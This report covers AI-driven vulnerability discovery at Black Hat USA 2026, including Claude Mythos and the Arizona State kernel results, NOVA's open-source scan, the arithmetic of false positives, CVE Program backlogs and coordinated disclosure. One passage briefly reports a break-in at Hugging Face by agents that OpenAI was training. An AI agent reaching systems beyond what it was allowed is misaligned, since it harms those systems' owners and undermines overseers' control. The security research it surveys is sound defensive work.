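# AI vulnerability discovery and accountability at Black Hat USA 2026

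## The conference and what led up to it

Black Hat USA is a yearly computer security conference in Las Vegas. It began in 1997 and has sister events in Canada, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Asia. The 2026 edition ran from 1 to 6 August at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center. In June, Black Hat had announced four days of training courses followed by two days of briefings, the research talks that get news coverage.

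Hanselman (2026), in *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences*, a podcast from the research firm S&P Global, put attendance at more than 23,000, which would be well above the previous two years. Black Hat (2025) counted 20,000 verified in-person attendees. Black Hat (2024) counted slightly more than 20,000, plus about 1,700 people who had registered only for online access. The 23,000 figure doesn't separate in-person from online attendance, so the real growth may be smaller.

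Fowler (2026), in *AI agents are teaming up. People should too*, a dispatch for Mastercard's newsroom, describes the crowd as researchers, security practitioners and business leaders. The price has something to do with that. According to Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), a Black Hat pass cost between $2,495 and $3,399. Two other security conferences share the city and the week: DEF CON, which draws enthusiasts and cost $520 to $600, and BSidesLV, which draws working professionals and cost $110. (Semgrep sells tools that check code for flaws, and it sponsored all three events.)

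The Black Hat programme includes both briefings, which have passed a review, and sponsored sessions, which are slots that companies buy. Outsiders can easily confuse the two. Black Hat advertised over 100 briefings and over 120 sponsored sessions for 2026, so roughly half the talks were sponsored. Suzy Pallett, the event's president, said in an interview that thousands of proposals came in and only a fraction were accepted (Villamil, 2026, *Cybersecurity peer review powers Black Hat*). A review board separate from the organisers judges each proposal for authenticity and relevance. Sponsored sessions do not go through the same review, and their wording differs accordingly. When Semgrep scored talks on a scale from attack to defence, the sponsored ones were far towards the defence end, which is what their sponsors sell.

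The review has limits. The schedule comes out well before speakers finish their slides, so the board can't check every number they later present. Many briefing speakers also work for security vendors. Black Hat filmed 101 of its 110 briefings in 2025 but took seven months to release the recordings to people without a pass. It released a few of the 2026 keynotes early, and on the 2025 timetable the rest of the recordings would follow in March 2027. Until then, most outsiders depend on abstracts, company posts and reporters.

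Rousseau (2026), in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, reviewed the programme a week beforehand for Straiker, a company that sells security for AI systems, and counted 35 of 121 briefings (nearly 29 per cent) as directly relevant to AI security or to the use of language models in attacks. Accounts of the week itself suggest a stronger focus on AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a visitor would have struggled to overhear a conversation about anything else. Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* described keynotes and briefings centred on models, agents, vulnerabilities and code, with hardly any mention of deepfakes or of the people who fall for scams. AI probably dominated the keynotes and informal conversation while accounting for less than a third of the briefings.

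Semgrep's staff labelled 2,295 talks from the 2025 and 2026 editions of all three Las Vegas events, using the same 27 topics for both years. They found that the share of talks discussing AI had risen by ten percentage points. They then sorted the AI talks by whether the wording leaned towards attack or defence. The number leaning towards attack rose from 23 to 47, while the number leaning towards defence fell from 19 to 17.

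The second of those changes is a difference of only two talks, too small to matter. The doubling is harder to dismiss, but it rests on a small part of the material. The two groups together contain 42 talks for 2025, while DEF CON alone had 105 talks that year with AI as a primary theme, so most AI talks must have fallen into neither group. For 2026, Semgrep also had little besides titles and abstracts. Speakers write abstracts to pitch their talks, and a talk about breaking something is easier to pitch. The talks themselves can be more sober. Semgrep analysed 556 transcripts from 2025 and found that the average talk was sceptical in tone at all three events.

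### The life of a flaw

Most of the arguments at the conference concerned some stage in the life of a software mistake, and an invented example shows these stages. A programmer writing a shared calendar forgets a check, so anyone with an account can read anyone else's appointments. A mistake like this, which lets someone do what the software should forbid, is called a vulnerability, or flaw. The calendar otherwise works, and other companies build it into their products. Nobody notices the flaw for six years.

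If the person who finds the flaw is a criminal, they will next develop an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. The calendar's maker may not hear about it until customers start complaining. The flaw is called a zero-day until the maker fixes it, whether or not the maker knows about it.

If the finder is a researcher instead, the usual course is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the maker privately so that a fix can be ready before the flaw becomes public. The report joins a queue with many others, and someone has to do triage, which means checking which reports are real and which are urgent. Some will be false positives, reports of flaws that don't exist. Triage is tedious and takes skilled people. Semgrep describes the familiar case of a company that runs a scanner (a program that reads code and lists suspicious places) on its own software, gets four hundred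 findings, and quietly stops looking at them because many are wrong.

Once the calendar flaw passes triage, it needs an identifier that everyone can use. This comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which keeps the worldwide catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities and is overseen by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Each entry is called a CVE and has a unique number. Organisations allowed to issue these numbers are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), and large software makers often number the flaws in their own products. Without the number, a hospital that uses the calendar inside another product has no easy way to know that the flaw in the news also affects its own systems.

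The number usually comes with a severity score from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS. A flaw that exposes appointments but gives no control over the machine would score somewhere in the middle.

The maker writes a patch and publishes it. News coverage often stops there, but the flaw remains on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch, and attackers can now read about it too. Installing takes time because a careful organisation tests the patch first. *Black Hat USA 2026*, an article by Tony Anscombe on WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, describes how an organisation that patches slowly stays exposed, while one that patches without testing may find that its other software no longer works with the new version.

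If all goes well, a flaw goes through six steps: it is written, found, reported, given an identifying number, and patched, and then thousands of separate owners install the patch. Someone may also exploit the flaw at any point after it is found. AI has made finding flaws much cheaper, and the speakers disagreed about whether the other steps can keep up.

Attackers also have ways in other than flaws, so newly found flaws don't automatically lead to an equal number of new break-ins. Eric Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, argued after the conference that attackers do the simplest thing that works, which for an average company is more likely to involve a default password than a subtle flaw that only AI could find. The investigations summarised in Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) fit that view, since three quarters of those completed involved identity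 or privilege (who can log in and what they may do once inside).

### Claude Mythos and the summer's patches

People have used software to look for flaws for decades. By 2026, they had also begun using AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or company software. An agent looking for flaws can read code, form a guess, run the program to test the guess, and try again. How well it does this depends partly on the model and partly on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, splits its work into steps and checks its output.

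Findings need checking because a language model will readily describe a flaw that isn't there. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's 2025 Black Hat talk on this problem proposed requiring a working demonstration in a real browser instead of trusting the model's description. Zong Cao and colleagues sorted the available designs by what does the checking. A conventional scanner can run first and a language model filter its findings, the model can lead the search and the scanner verify the results, or the model can do the whole job alone. False positives came up in 64 of the 556 talks from 2025 for which Semgrep had transcripts, so the worry was well established a year before the events described here.

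Semgrep credits Claude Mythos, a later model from the AI company Anthropic, with bearing out an idea from the 2025 talks, that a model able to demonstrate the flaws it reports could cut false positives dramatically. The most widely repeated figure was 479, the number of vulnerabilities Mythos had found in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. WeLiveSecurity got the figure third-hand: a Washington Post article in June reported it, a keynote speaker at Black Hat cited the article, and Anscombe wrote down what the speaker said. The count also doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could exploit. Still, the kernel is among the most closely read pieces of software, and a few hundred unknown flaws in it came as a shock. Hanselman describes the fear that followed, that more disclosures would arrive at once than anyone could fix in time.

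Mythos was not the only AI system finding flaws. Virtualization Review reports that, in research published around the conference, an autonomous system went through 3,915 open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) in two months and confirmed 14,090 flaws, an average of about 3.6 per project. More than 99 per cent of them were new. The system did the confirming itself, so maintainers would still have to agree that each flaw was real and worth fixing.

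Efforts to fix vulnerabilities also showed signs of strain. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes in a monthly release known as Patch Tuesday. Anscombe counts 169 CVEs in the April release, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, when the release included zero-days that attackers were already exploiting. The June and July total of 1,193 is about four times the total for April and May.

The monthly counts may not be comparable, because only 208 of June's 571 were what Anscombe calls direct Microsoft CVEs, and the other months come without that split. If the April and May figures covered only Microsoft's own flaws, the comparable rise from May to June would be from 118 to 208, which is steep but far less than fivefold. Anscombe offers the counts as a sign of pressure on defenders and does not say how many of the flaws AI found. The distinction hardly matters to the people who install patches,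 since they face the whole batch either way. In July the White House set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate the finding and fixing of flaws.

### Two themes and three days of keynotes

Anscombe wrote three articles about the conference in August, which together cover the two questions that ran through it. In the article with the patch counts, Anscombe asks whether a surge in discovery will eventually make software safer, and hopes that discoveries will peak and then decline, but admits this may be misplaced optimism. A second WeLiveSecurity article surveys the week and argues that people should be accountable for the outcome of an AI's work because they set its tasks and limits. The third applies that view to the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was training.

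ESET sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry, but that interest is hard to see in the first article, since having few flaws left to find would be bad for the security business. A better reason for caution about Anscombe's account is that he had already been arguing the accountability theme in his own talks for months. Others who attended came away with a similar pair of topics, which gives his account some support. Geller named the future of the CVE Program as the most common theme of the sessions he attended, and AI governance as the other big one.

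The keynotes took place on three days. CIO Dive reports that Sean Cairncross, the White House National Cyber Director, opened them on Tuesday 4 August. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) covers that opening session, a discussion with Misha Laskin, the head of Reflection AI. A panel of officials followed: Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA; Katherine Sutton, the Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy; and Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's Cyber Division. Geller noticed that few other senior government officials had come. OpenAI's session on the Hugging Face break-in was a very late addition to the agenda.

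David Weston of Microsoft opened Wednesday with a keynote that Microsoft (2026) had announced in July as "The End of Rare: Defending When Offense Is Cheap". Yan Shoshitaishvili, an associate professor at Arizona State University and the speaker who had cited the 479 kernel flaws, presented "Vulnerability Research in the Agentic Age" on Thursday 6 August. TheNote's *Black Hat preview* lists the start time as 9:15 a.m.

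## The Arizona State keynote on finding Linux kernel flaws with AI

In his keynote, Yan Shoshitaishvili described how he and a group of undergraduates at Arizona State University tried to find as many kernel flaws with older models as the 479 credited to Claude Mythos. Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos, so the result mattered to everyone who had to use other models, including criminals.

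The counts come from Anscombe's article for WeLiveSecurity, which rounds all of them except the 479. Earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models found around 300 flaws. The team attributed the gap to the workflows behind the Mythos result. A workflow is the series of steps a harness takes a model through. When the team built similar workflows around three GPT models, the count rose to around 600. It reached about 1,000 after they trained the models using the properties of known vulnerabilities. By then, they were finding flaws faster than they could report them.

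If the Arizona State results are taken at face value, older models went from well behind Mythos to finding twice as many flaws, mostly because of what the team built around them. Restricting access to one strong model would then do little to keep flaw-finding out of the wrong hands. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), quotes a similar argument from a June letter by more than 100 security experts and company leaders, who called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were objecting to government restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down how special Mythos was, but the Arizona State counts support their point.

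It is harder to say how much of the rise came from the workflow. The 600 came from three GPT models, and Anscombe does not say whether the same three had produced the 300. That matters because different models find different flaws. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) describes a test at the security company Palo Alto Networks in which several models searched the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, 185 of which no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. Adding a model can therefore raise the total considerably even if the workflow has not improved. Anscombe also gives no running times or costs, and an agent that searches for longer will usually find more.

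The benchmark of 479 has a similar weakness, because nobody has presented it as the most that Mythos could find. Exceeding it shows that the older models can do much of the same work, but not that they would outperform Mythos under equal conditions.

The last step, from 600 to 1,000, depends on what "trained" means. It could mean further training in the technical sense, where developers adjust the model itself using examples. People also use the word loosely for putting examples into the instructions. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, an October paper from the same university, describe something closer to the loose sense in a neighbouring project. They gave agents the details of old flaws in 24 widely used C libraries and had them look for the same flaws in versions that AI had rewritten in the language Rust. A single pass found several per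 library on average. (The keynote covered the rewriting too, according to Forrester.)

It makes sense that this works, because programmers repeat each other's mistakes and an agent can use a description of an old one to look for others. Such descriptions also steer the search towards familiar kinds of flaw, so many of the extra 400 may resemble flaws that people already understood.

### What a workflow adds to a model

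The kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, which is more than a model can take in at once. Performance also often drops as more code goes into the model's context (the text it can consider at one time), even when there is room left, according to an abstract on the website of the conference organiser SecWest for a talk by Yuhao Jiang, a doctoral student at Northwestern University. A workflow therefore starts by choosing which code to look at and what to look for.

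Bajaj and colleagues did this for XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, by pairing each module they wanted to examine with each type of flaw and giving the agent one pair at a time. One of the flaws they found was a size check written the wrong way round, directly beneath a comment that described the correct behaviour. Anyone who read those lines looking for that type of flaw would have spotted it. The flaw shipped in September 2023, and Apple fixed it in March 2026.

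Next, the agent proposes a specific flaw and where it might occur. For Windows drivers, whose source code is mostly secret, the group found it useful to have agents work out a driver's purpose and guess its likely weaknesses before reading how it worked. Agents that went straight to the details tended to fixate on code that merely looked suspicious.

The agent then tests the guess, usually by writing a small program that should trigger the flaw and running it. Researchers can use a special kernel build that reports an error as soon as the kernel touches memory it shouldn't. If nothing happens, the agent drops the guess or gathers more evidence and tries again.

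Somebody also has to remove duplicates. One mistake can cause dozens of crashes that look different, and automated testing tools can produce hundreds of crashes from one piece of software. A total that includes duplicates counts crashes rather than the mistakes that cause them. The final stage is a report that explains the cause, includes the demonstration and ideally offers a fix. The Arizona State team held itself to that standard, which is part of why its reporting fell behind.

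CVE-2026-31419, one of the kernel flaws the group found, was a timing mistake in networking code that let one part of the kernel change a list while another part was still working through it. The flaw survived from January 2022 to March 2026, although Google had been running a fuzzer, an automated tool that tests programs with varied inputs, on the kernel since 2016. Fuzzers favour inputs that reach new code. This flaw depended on an unlucky order of events and involved no new code, so nothing directed the fuzzer to keep testing there.

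The AI agent identified that the functions involved were related and directed the fuzzer at them. Once it had a crash, it worked out the cause without help, over several hours and many failed attempts. The fix changed one line. The agent was stuck for two days on the exploit that the group built to claim a $10,000 reward from Google, until a human expert found a way forward. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that on a well-defended kernel, complex flaws still need human expertise at critical steps.

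### Why most alarms are false

Of these stages, testing does the most to make a large count believable. The reason is arithmetic, and an invented example shows it.

Suppose an agent checks 10,000 places in a program, and 50 of them (0.5 per cent) contain a real flaw. The agent catches 90 per cent of the flaws and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the 9,950 sound places. The developer receives about 543 reports, of which 45 are correct and about 498 are false, so about 8 per cent are real. At an hour per report, the developer spends about twelve hours reading for each real flaw found.

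Suppose a test then rejects 99 per cent of the false alarms and, for simplicity, passes every real flaw. Five false alarms remain alongside the 45 real flaws, so 90 per cent of the reports are now correct, even though the agent's judgement hasn't improved. The table also shows what happens when the test is weaker or flaws are rarer.

| Set-up | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
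| Agent alone | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| With a test that rejects 99% of false alarms | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| With a test that rejects 90% of false alarms | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| With the 99% test, but only 0.05% of places flawed | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |

The bottom row shows a problem for heavily checked software such as the kernel. As people fix flaws, the remaining ones get rarer, so the same agent with the same test produces a list with a larger share of false reports.

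Brendan Dolan-Gavitt raised this problem at Black Hat in 2025, in the talk that proposed demonstrations in a real browser, "AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives" ("offsec" is offensive security, or attacking systems to test them). The summary in Conference Intel's *Black Hat USA 2025* attributes the problem to the base rate fallacy, in which people judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the thing it detects is. According to Nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, people in 2025 typically asked a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write them up, which sometimes worked very well but mostly produced reports that nobody could reproduce.

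Real tests are worse than the one in the example in two ways. First, they reject some real flaws, because an agent can be right about a flaw and still fail to demonstrate it. When Bajaj and colleagues asked agents for an input that would trigger a suspected flaw in a Windows driver, the agents rarely found one, though a success was strong evidence that the flaw was real. If agents failed to demonstrate a third of the 45 real flaws in the example, the list would still be 86 per cent correct, but 20 of the original 50 flaws would go unreported.

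They also let false alarms through. Bajaj and colleagues had agents examine about 25 web applications, and the agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a demonstration that they had run. A second round of automated triage kept only flaws that a remote attacker could use, which halved the number. Reviewers still found many false positives among the rest. Some of the flaws existed only in the test set-up. In another case, an agent's demonstration worked and appeared to show one user getting access to another's data, but the application was supposed to give both users the same data.

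A test therefore depends on a correct definition of what should not happen. Memory corruption in a kernel is always wrong, but judging a web application's behaviour requires knowing what its owner intended. ProjectDiscovery's *Everyone is finding vulns. The hard part is proving them* reports a false positive rate of around 10 to 20 per cent for this kind of work, even though the company's agent deployed the applications and built working exploits against them. That is a vendor's figure for its own product, but it is close to the 10 per cent in the worked example.

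### What the figure of 1,000 leaves open

Anscombe's account does not give the severity of the Arizona State flaws. The number of flaws doesn't measure how serious they are, because a kernel flaw can give an attacker full control of a machine or just cause a crash in rare conditions.

It doesn't give the overlap with Mythos either. Together, the two efforts found between about 1,000 flaws, if the team's 1,000 included all 479 of the Mythos flaws, and nearly 1,500, if the lists had nothing in common. Outsiders couldn't have compared the lists when Mythos first appeared. Anthropic withheld the details then because, it said, more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched.

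The largest gap is the share of flaws that kernel maintainers have confirmed. The October paper gives some figures, but apparently for separate work, since the group's kernel searches in that paper used Claude Opus 4.6 and a fuzzer, while the keynote used GPT models. Bajaj and colleagues report around 200 unique kernel crashes. More than 20 had received CVE numbers, and the group was still disclosing the rest. A figure near 1,000 is still believable, because OpenAI counted 948 distinct kernel flaws in a study that Kovacs (2026) covered in November in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

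Elsewhere, totals shrink a good deal between discovery and repair. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* lists more than 10,000 candidates from the first results of the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos with large companies. Of these, 6,202 were rated high or critical. People had validated 1,726 as real and confirmed 1,094 as serious, and 97 had patches. The headline wrongly calls the 10,000 candidates CVEs. The validated total leaves out candidates that nobody has reviewed yet as well as false ones, so these figures do not show a failure rate of over 80 per cent.

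Smaller projects have reported far fewer than 1,000 flaws, but their results are better documented, with confirmation from the software's maintainers. The team behind FuzzingBrain came fourth in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest. The finalists' systems had together found 18 zero-days in real open-source software by August 2025. The team then ran its system on 26 open-source projects and found 62 vulnerabilities, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36. In *From Discovery to Patch*, Jiang reports 90 zero-days that maintainers have confirmed, including some in the Linux kernel. Of the 90, 62 have been fixed.

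Reaching that agreement takes work, as Schmalbach shows with a kernel flaw that the security company Qualys found using Mythos in July. The model identified the flaw and wrote a demonstration. Qualys's researchers then went through its reasoning, reproduced the exploit, checked every technical claim and coordinated the release with the kernel's maintainers. A team with 1,000 flaws would have to repeat this work for each one.

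### The scan of 3,915 projects

Palo Alto Networks reported the largest count of conference week, 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects. Its researchers found them with NOVA, a system they built that was also used in the comparison of models on 14 projects. Zou's report on NOVA appeared on 4 August, two days before Shoshitaishvili's keynote.

For each project, NOVA's workflow goes through the history, reads the code, lists candidate flaws, writes a working demonstration, replays it in a clean environment, drafts a patch and produces a report. Different agents do different jobs, and some only argue against findings. No person takes part until a final review. "Confirmed" means only that a flaw passed these automated checks.

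The replay should eliminate most invented flaws, but the web application results at Arizona State show that it is weakest on the type of flaw that makes up most of NOVA's findings. Only 4 per cent of the findings involved memory or calculation errors, which a crash can confirm. Adding flaws that exhaust a machine's resources brings the share to 8 per cent. Much of the remaining 92 per cent concerned matters such as who may see or change what, where a replay can show that something happens but not that it was forbidden. Zou gives no false positive rate for the 14,090, so the number that a maintainer would confirm could be well below that.

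When the researchers compared their findings with public records, 85 matched, or 0.6 per cent of the total. Most of those had become public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. Other people had found the same flaws independently, which is good evidence that those 85 are real.

The number of flaws also varied widely around the average of 3.6 per project. Nearly all the projects, 3,833 of them, were in Go, JavaScript or its relative TypeScript, where many packages are small, and they averaged 1.6 flaws each. The other 82 projects, about 2 per cent of the total, averaged 97 each and accounted for more than half of all the flaws. Among these were 17 projects in the web language PHP, which had 2,740 flaws between them.

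The 14,090 figure may also include some double counting. Zou describes 1,280 flaws in packages that other software builds on, and 4,141 cases in which an application could reach one of those flaws through its own code. Each case matters to whoever runs the application, but the cases add no new mistakes for a programmer to correct. Zou does not make clear whether the 14,090 includes these cases.

The severity of the findings also depends on the version of the CVSS standard used. Under version 3.1, 28.6 per cent scored high or critical, compared with 39.7 per cent under version 4.0, and the report's summary uses the higher figure. At the time, Palo Alto Networks was launching a product that shields unpatched software, and alarming totals help sell such products. The scan is still important, because even if only a quarter of the findings held up, it would have found about 3,500 flaws in two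 months. Google's OSS-Fuzz project, the main earlier effort of this kind, took about seven years to help find and fix 10,000.

### Whether people still have to build the workflow

Garrett Calpouzos attended the conference for Sonatype, a company that tracks flaws in open-source components. In *Major Themes at Black Hat 2026*, Calpouzos (2026) reports that the speakers who had found new vulnerabilities with AI had all directed the model through a handmade workflow that copied how they would have done the job themselves. None had simply told an agent to find something. Nearly all had got nonsensical false positives at first and had to adjust. One speaker's agent got so stuck on a false finding that he fed it fake data, which he called a placebo, to make it move on.

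Others who attended saw the same emphasis. Plaskett (2026), in *Postcards From Las Vegas*, highlights Ta-Lun Yen's talk "One Percent of the Tokens, All the Strategy", which proposed a method for searching the software inside embedded devices. Forrester found harnesses "everywhere", including at a sponsored lunch called "The Harness Wars", and expects the best harness to matter more than the smartest model. Vendors have a reason to promote harnesses, which they can sell, and a review board that looks for original research may prefer an elaborate method to a one-line prompt. Jiang's results are more direct evidence that the harness matters. According to the SecWest abstract, the purpose-built system found substantially more vulnerabilities than Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, while keeping false positives low.

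Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, provided a good counterexample earlier in the year when he used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable kernel flaws, one of which had gone unnoticed for 23 years. Michael Lynch's post *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Carlini as saying he had never found one like it before. Conference Intel's *Black-hat LLMs* describes the set-up as a single command. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quoted in April, expected that a large part of important vulnerability research would come to consist of pointing an agent at some code and typing "find me zero days".

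The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Claude Code is itself a harness, with tools for reading files and running programs, so Carlini still relied on a workflow, though not a custom one. Carlini also had hundreds more candidates and no time to validate them. A short prompt was enough to produce the guesses, but a person still had to do the testing that a custom workflow would have automated.

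The simple approach may also work better on the kernel than on other software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that language models do best on material like their training data, and gives the Linux kernel as an example. Bajaj and colleagues tried an agent on the software inside small devices, which is far less familiar. When they just asked it for vulnerabilities, its guesses were hard to check and often wrong. It did better once they had it identify the open-source parts of the software and test each idea. In one case it reported blank encryption keys as a flaw, then withdrew the claim after captured Bluetooth traffic showed that the device never used that code. The agent needed human help to get such evidence. It asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records wireless traffic, and suggested brands and models.

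## The CVE Program and the flood of reports

After an AI agent finds and demonstrates a flaw, both the people who can fix it and the people who use the software need to know about it. The CVE Program exists mainly to inform the users. The non-profit research organisation MITRE runs the program for CISA, its only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By April 2026, after 27 years, the catalogue held 327,000 records. The program recorded about 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026.

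### From report to record

By August, more than 530 CNAs could issue CVE numbers. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, assigns its own numbers and is an example of how much of the work people do.

Under curl's disclosure policy, private reports go to a trusted team of seven long-time maintainers. They first decide whether a report describes a security problem, then how severe it is. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes on daniel.haxx.se that the second decision is at least as hard as the first, because researchers usually rate a flaw several degrees worse than the team does. Reaching agreement can take a lot of discussion, and the team sometimes overrules the researcher.

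The team then assigns a number. The record describing the flaw and the affected versions may come much later. For minor flaws, which curl now fixes in public, Stenberg explains on daniel.haxx.se that the record isn't published until curl ships a release with the fix, perhaps several weeks after the number first appears. Until then, anyone can learn about the flaw from curl's repositories, but most companies won't, because their tools read the catalogue.

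Vulnerability reports are harder to handle when the software has no clear owner. AI tools report flaws in abandoned projects and in components buried inside other products, and these cases go to a few CNAs "of last resort". Daniel Larson of CISA discussed these cases on 30 July at an online forum on AI-enabled discovery, which had more than 700 registrants from 70 countries. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), he said these CNAs may have to decide on incomplete information, while the suppliers who could provide the missing details are overloaded.

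Other databases then copy the record and add what it lacks, such as a severity score. The best known is the National Vulnerability Database, which belongs to NIST, the US standards institute. NIST has fallen behind. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that it reclassified about 29,000 backlogged entries as "Not Scheduled". Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE board, thinks this less disastrous than it sounds. Writing as todb (2026), in *Dispatch from VulnCon*, Beardsley argues that Vulnrichment, a CISA project, has already mostly taken over the first round of risk ratings. (Beardsley used to run CISA's vulnerability response section, so this is an informed view but hardly a neutral one.)

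Finally, each company has to match the record to its own machines. Aubrey Olandt of the Linux company Red Hat told the forum that inconsistent product names and missing identifiers often force people to do this by hand.

Publishing CVEs involves so many people that the number published partly reflects how many of them are at work. A dip in the count often means staff were ill or on holiday, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

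### Reports that are harder to reject

People who run the program spoke on panels at Black Hat on 6 August and at DEF CON the next day. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) covered both. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, said that GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVEs so far in 2026, which she believed was a record for any CNA in a year. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) gives a count of 45,207 for the national database on 27 July. If that is a fair guide, GitHub published about one in seven of the flaws recorded by the time of the panels. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability response branch, said that her team had between 360 and 400 cases open at a time. She said this was clearly more than a year before but gave no earlier figure.

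Ficorilli described the first four months of 2026 as full of "AI slop", inaccurate reports generated with AI and submitted unchecked. Since then, she said, most AI reports had been valid. Some projects saw the improvement sooner. In March, hanno (2026) started a discussion on a kernel developers' social network. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, said there that AI's new ability to find vulnerabilities was real, and a curl developer also reported many accurate finds. Well-known projects like these may attract more careful finders, whereas GitHub also sees reports to thousands of small ones.

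As reports have improved, the remaining false ones take longer to check. Maintainers could often reject slop in a minute because it referred to a file or function that didn't exist, but false reports now tend to be well written and plausible. Ficorilli said that checking one can take so long that a maintainer may find it easier to assume it is valid and fix whatever it describes. If the project also issues a CVE number, the catalogue then lists something that was never a flaw.

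Respondents to a survey at the July forum disagreed about whether the quality of reports had risen or fallen. Most saw more noise, while a few said that the share of valid reports had improved but their backlog kept growing. The CVE Program interprets the responses to mean that polished reports have replaced obvious slop but still take a lot of work to check. All the participants had signed up for an event about the problem, and nearly half handled incoming reports, so the survey probably overstates how bad the problem is elsewhere.

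Anthropic's own findings are among the better reports. According to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, warning that they might include false positives. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight. Even that number is uncertain, because VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, compared an earlier version of the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger and found 421 patched flaws in one and 202 in the other.

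### How a small excess becomes a large backlog

Suppose a team can check 300 reports a week and receives 400. It is keeping up with three quarters of its work, which doesn't sound like a crisis. But the 100 it misses each week are still there the next week. If the team handles reports in the order they arrive, the wait for a new one grows like this:

| Weeks since the excess began | Reports waiting | Wait for a new report |
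|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 9 days |
| 13 | 1,300 | 30 days |
| 26 | 2,600 | 61 days |
| 52 | 5,200 | 121 days |

From about the thirty-ninth week, a new report waits more than 90 days before anyone reads it. By then the finder may have already published it, because finders often set a deadline after which they publish. Anthropic's is 90 days, as VulnCheck notes. A real team would read the most urgent reports first, but it has to look at a report to know whether it is urgent.

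Convincing false reports take longer to check, so they increase the backlog even if the number of incoming reports stays the same. If a quarter of the 400 weekly reports take twice as long to check as before, the same team gets through 240 a week, and the backlog after a year is 8,320. Without that slowdown, the backlog after a year is 5,200, and it stays there if the team then expands to 400 a week. To clear it within another year, the team needs to handle 500 a week, two thirds more than it started with.

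After about four months of what Stenberg called huge pressure, the curl team temporarily stopped accepting security reports, a break it named the "summer of bliss" (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). It also delayed its next release by two weeks, to 2 September, to leave time for any reports that had piled up by early August. Resilient Cyber reports that some other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

### Whether coordinated disclosure still works

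The Arizona State team found flaws faster than it could write reports, so a backlog formed before any maintainer was involved. The team considered coordinated disclosure already broken. The reason, according to WeLiveSecurity, is that disclosing a flaw often increases the risk.

The risk is highest before most owners have installed the patch, when attackers can study both the patch and the public record. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning known flaws into exploits rather than to a flood of new zero-days, and thought attackers might be using AI to compare software before and after a patch.

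Secrecy before a patch has weakened too. An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw quiet until a set date so that everyone affected can release a fix together. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) argues that this is impossible for the Linux kernel because too many vendors build on it, and cites Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw that people had planned to embargo in the spring. AI also makes it more likely that several researchers will find the same flaw, which VulnCheck has seen happen. If several researchers can find it, a criminal can too, and the embargo then protects only the attacker.

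But that is also the best reason for telling users. People who run a program can't protect it from a flaw they don't know about, so silence leaves them exposed to whoever finds it next. Shipping the fix without an announcement doesn't help much either, since attackers can still compare the two versions while owners have less reason to hurry. Attackers also exploit only about 1.4 per cent of published flaws, according to a VulnCheck estimate cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), and that share stayed steady as the total rose. For the flaws they did exploit, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which still leaves many owners time to patch.

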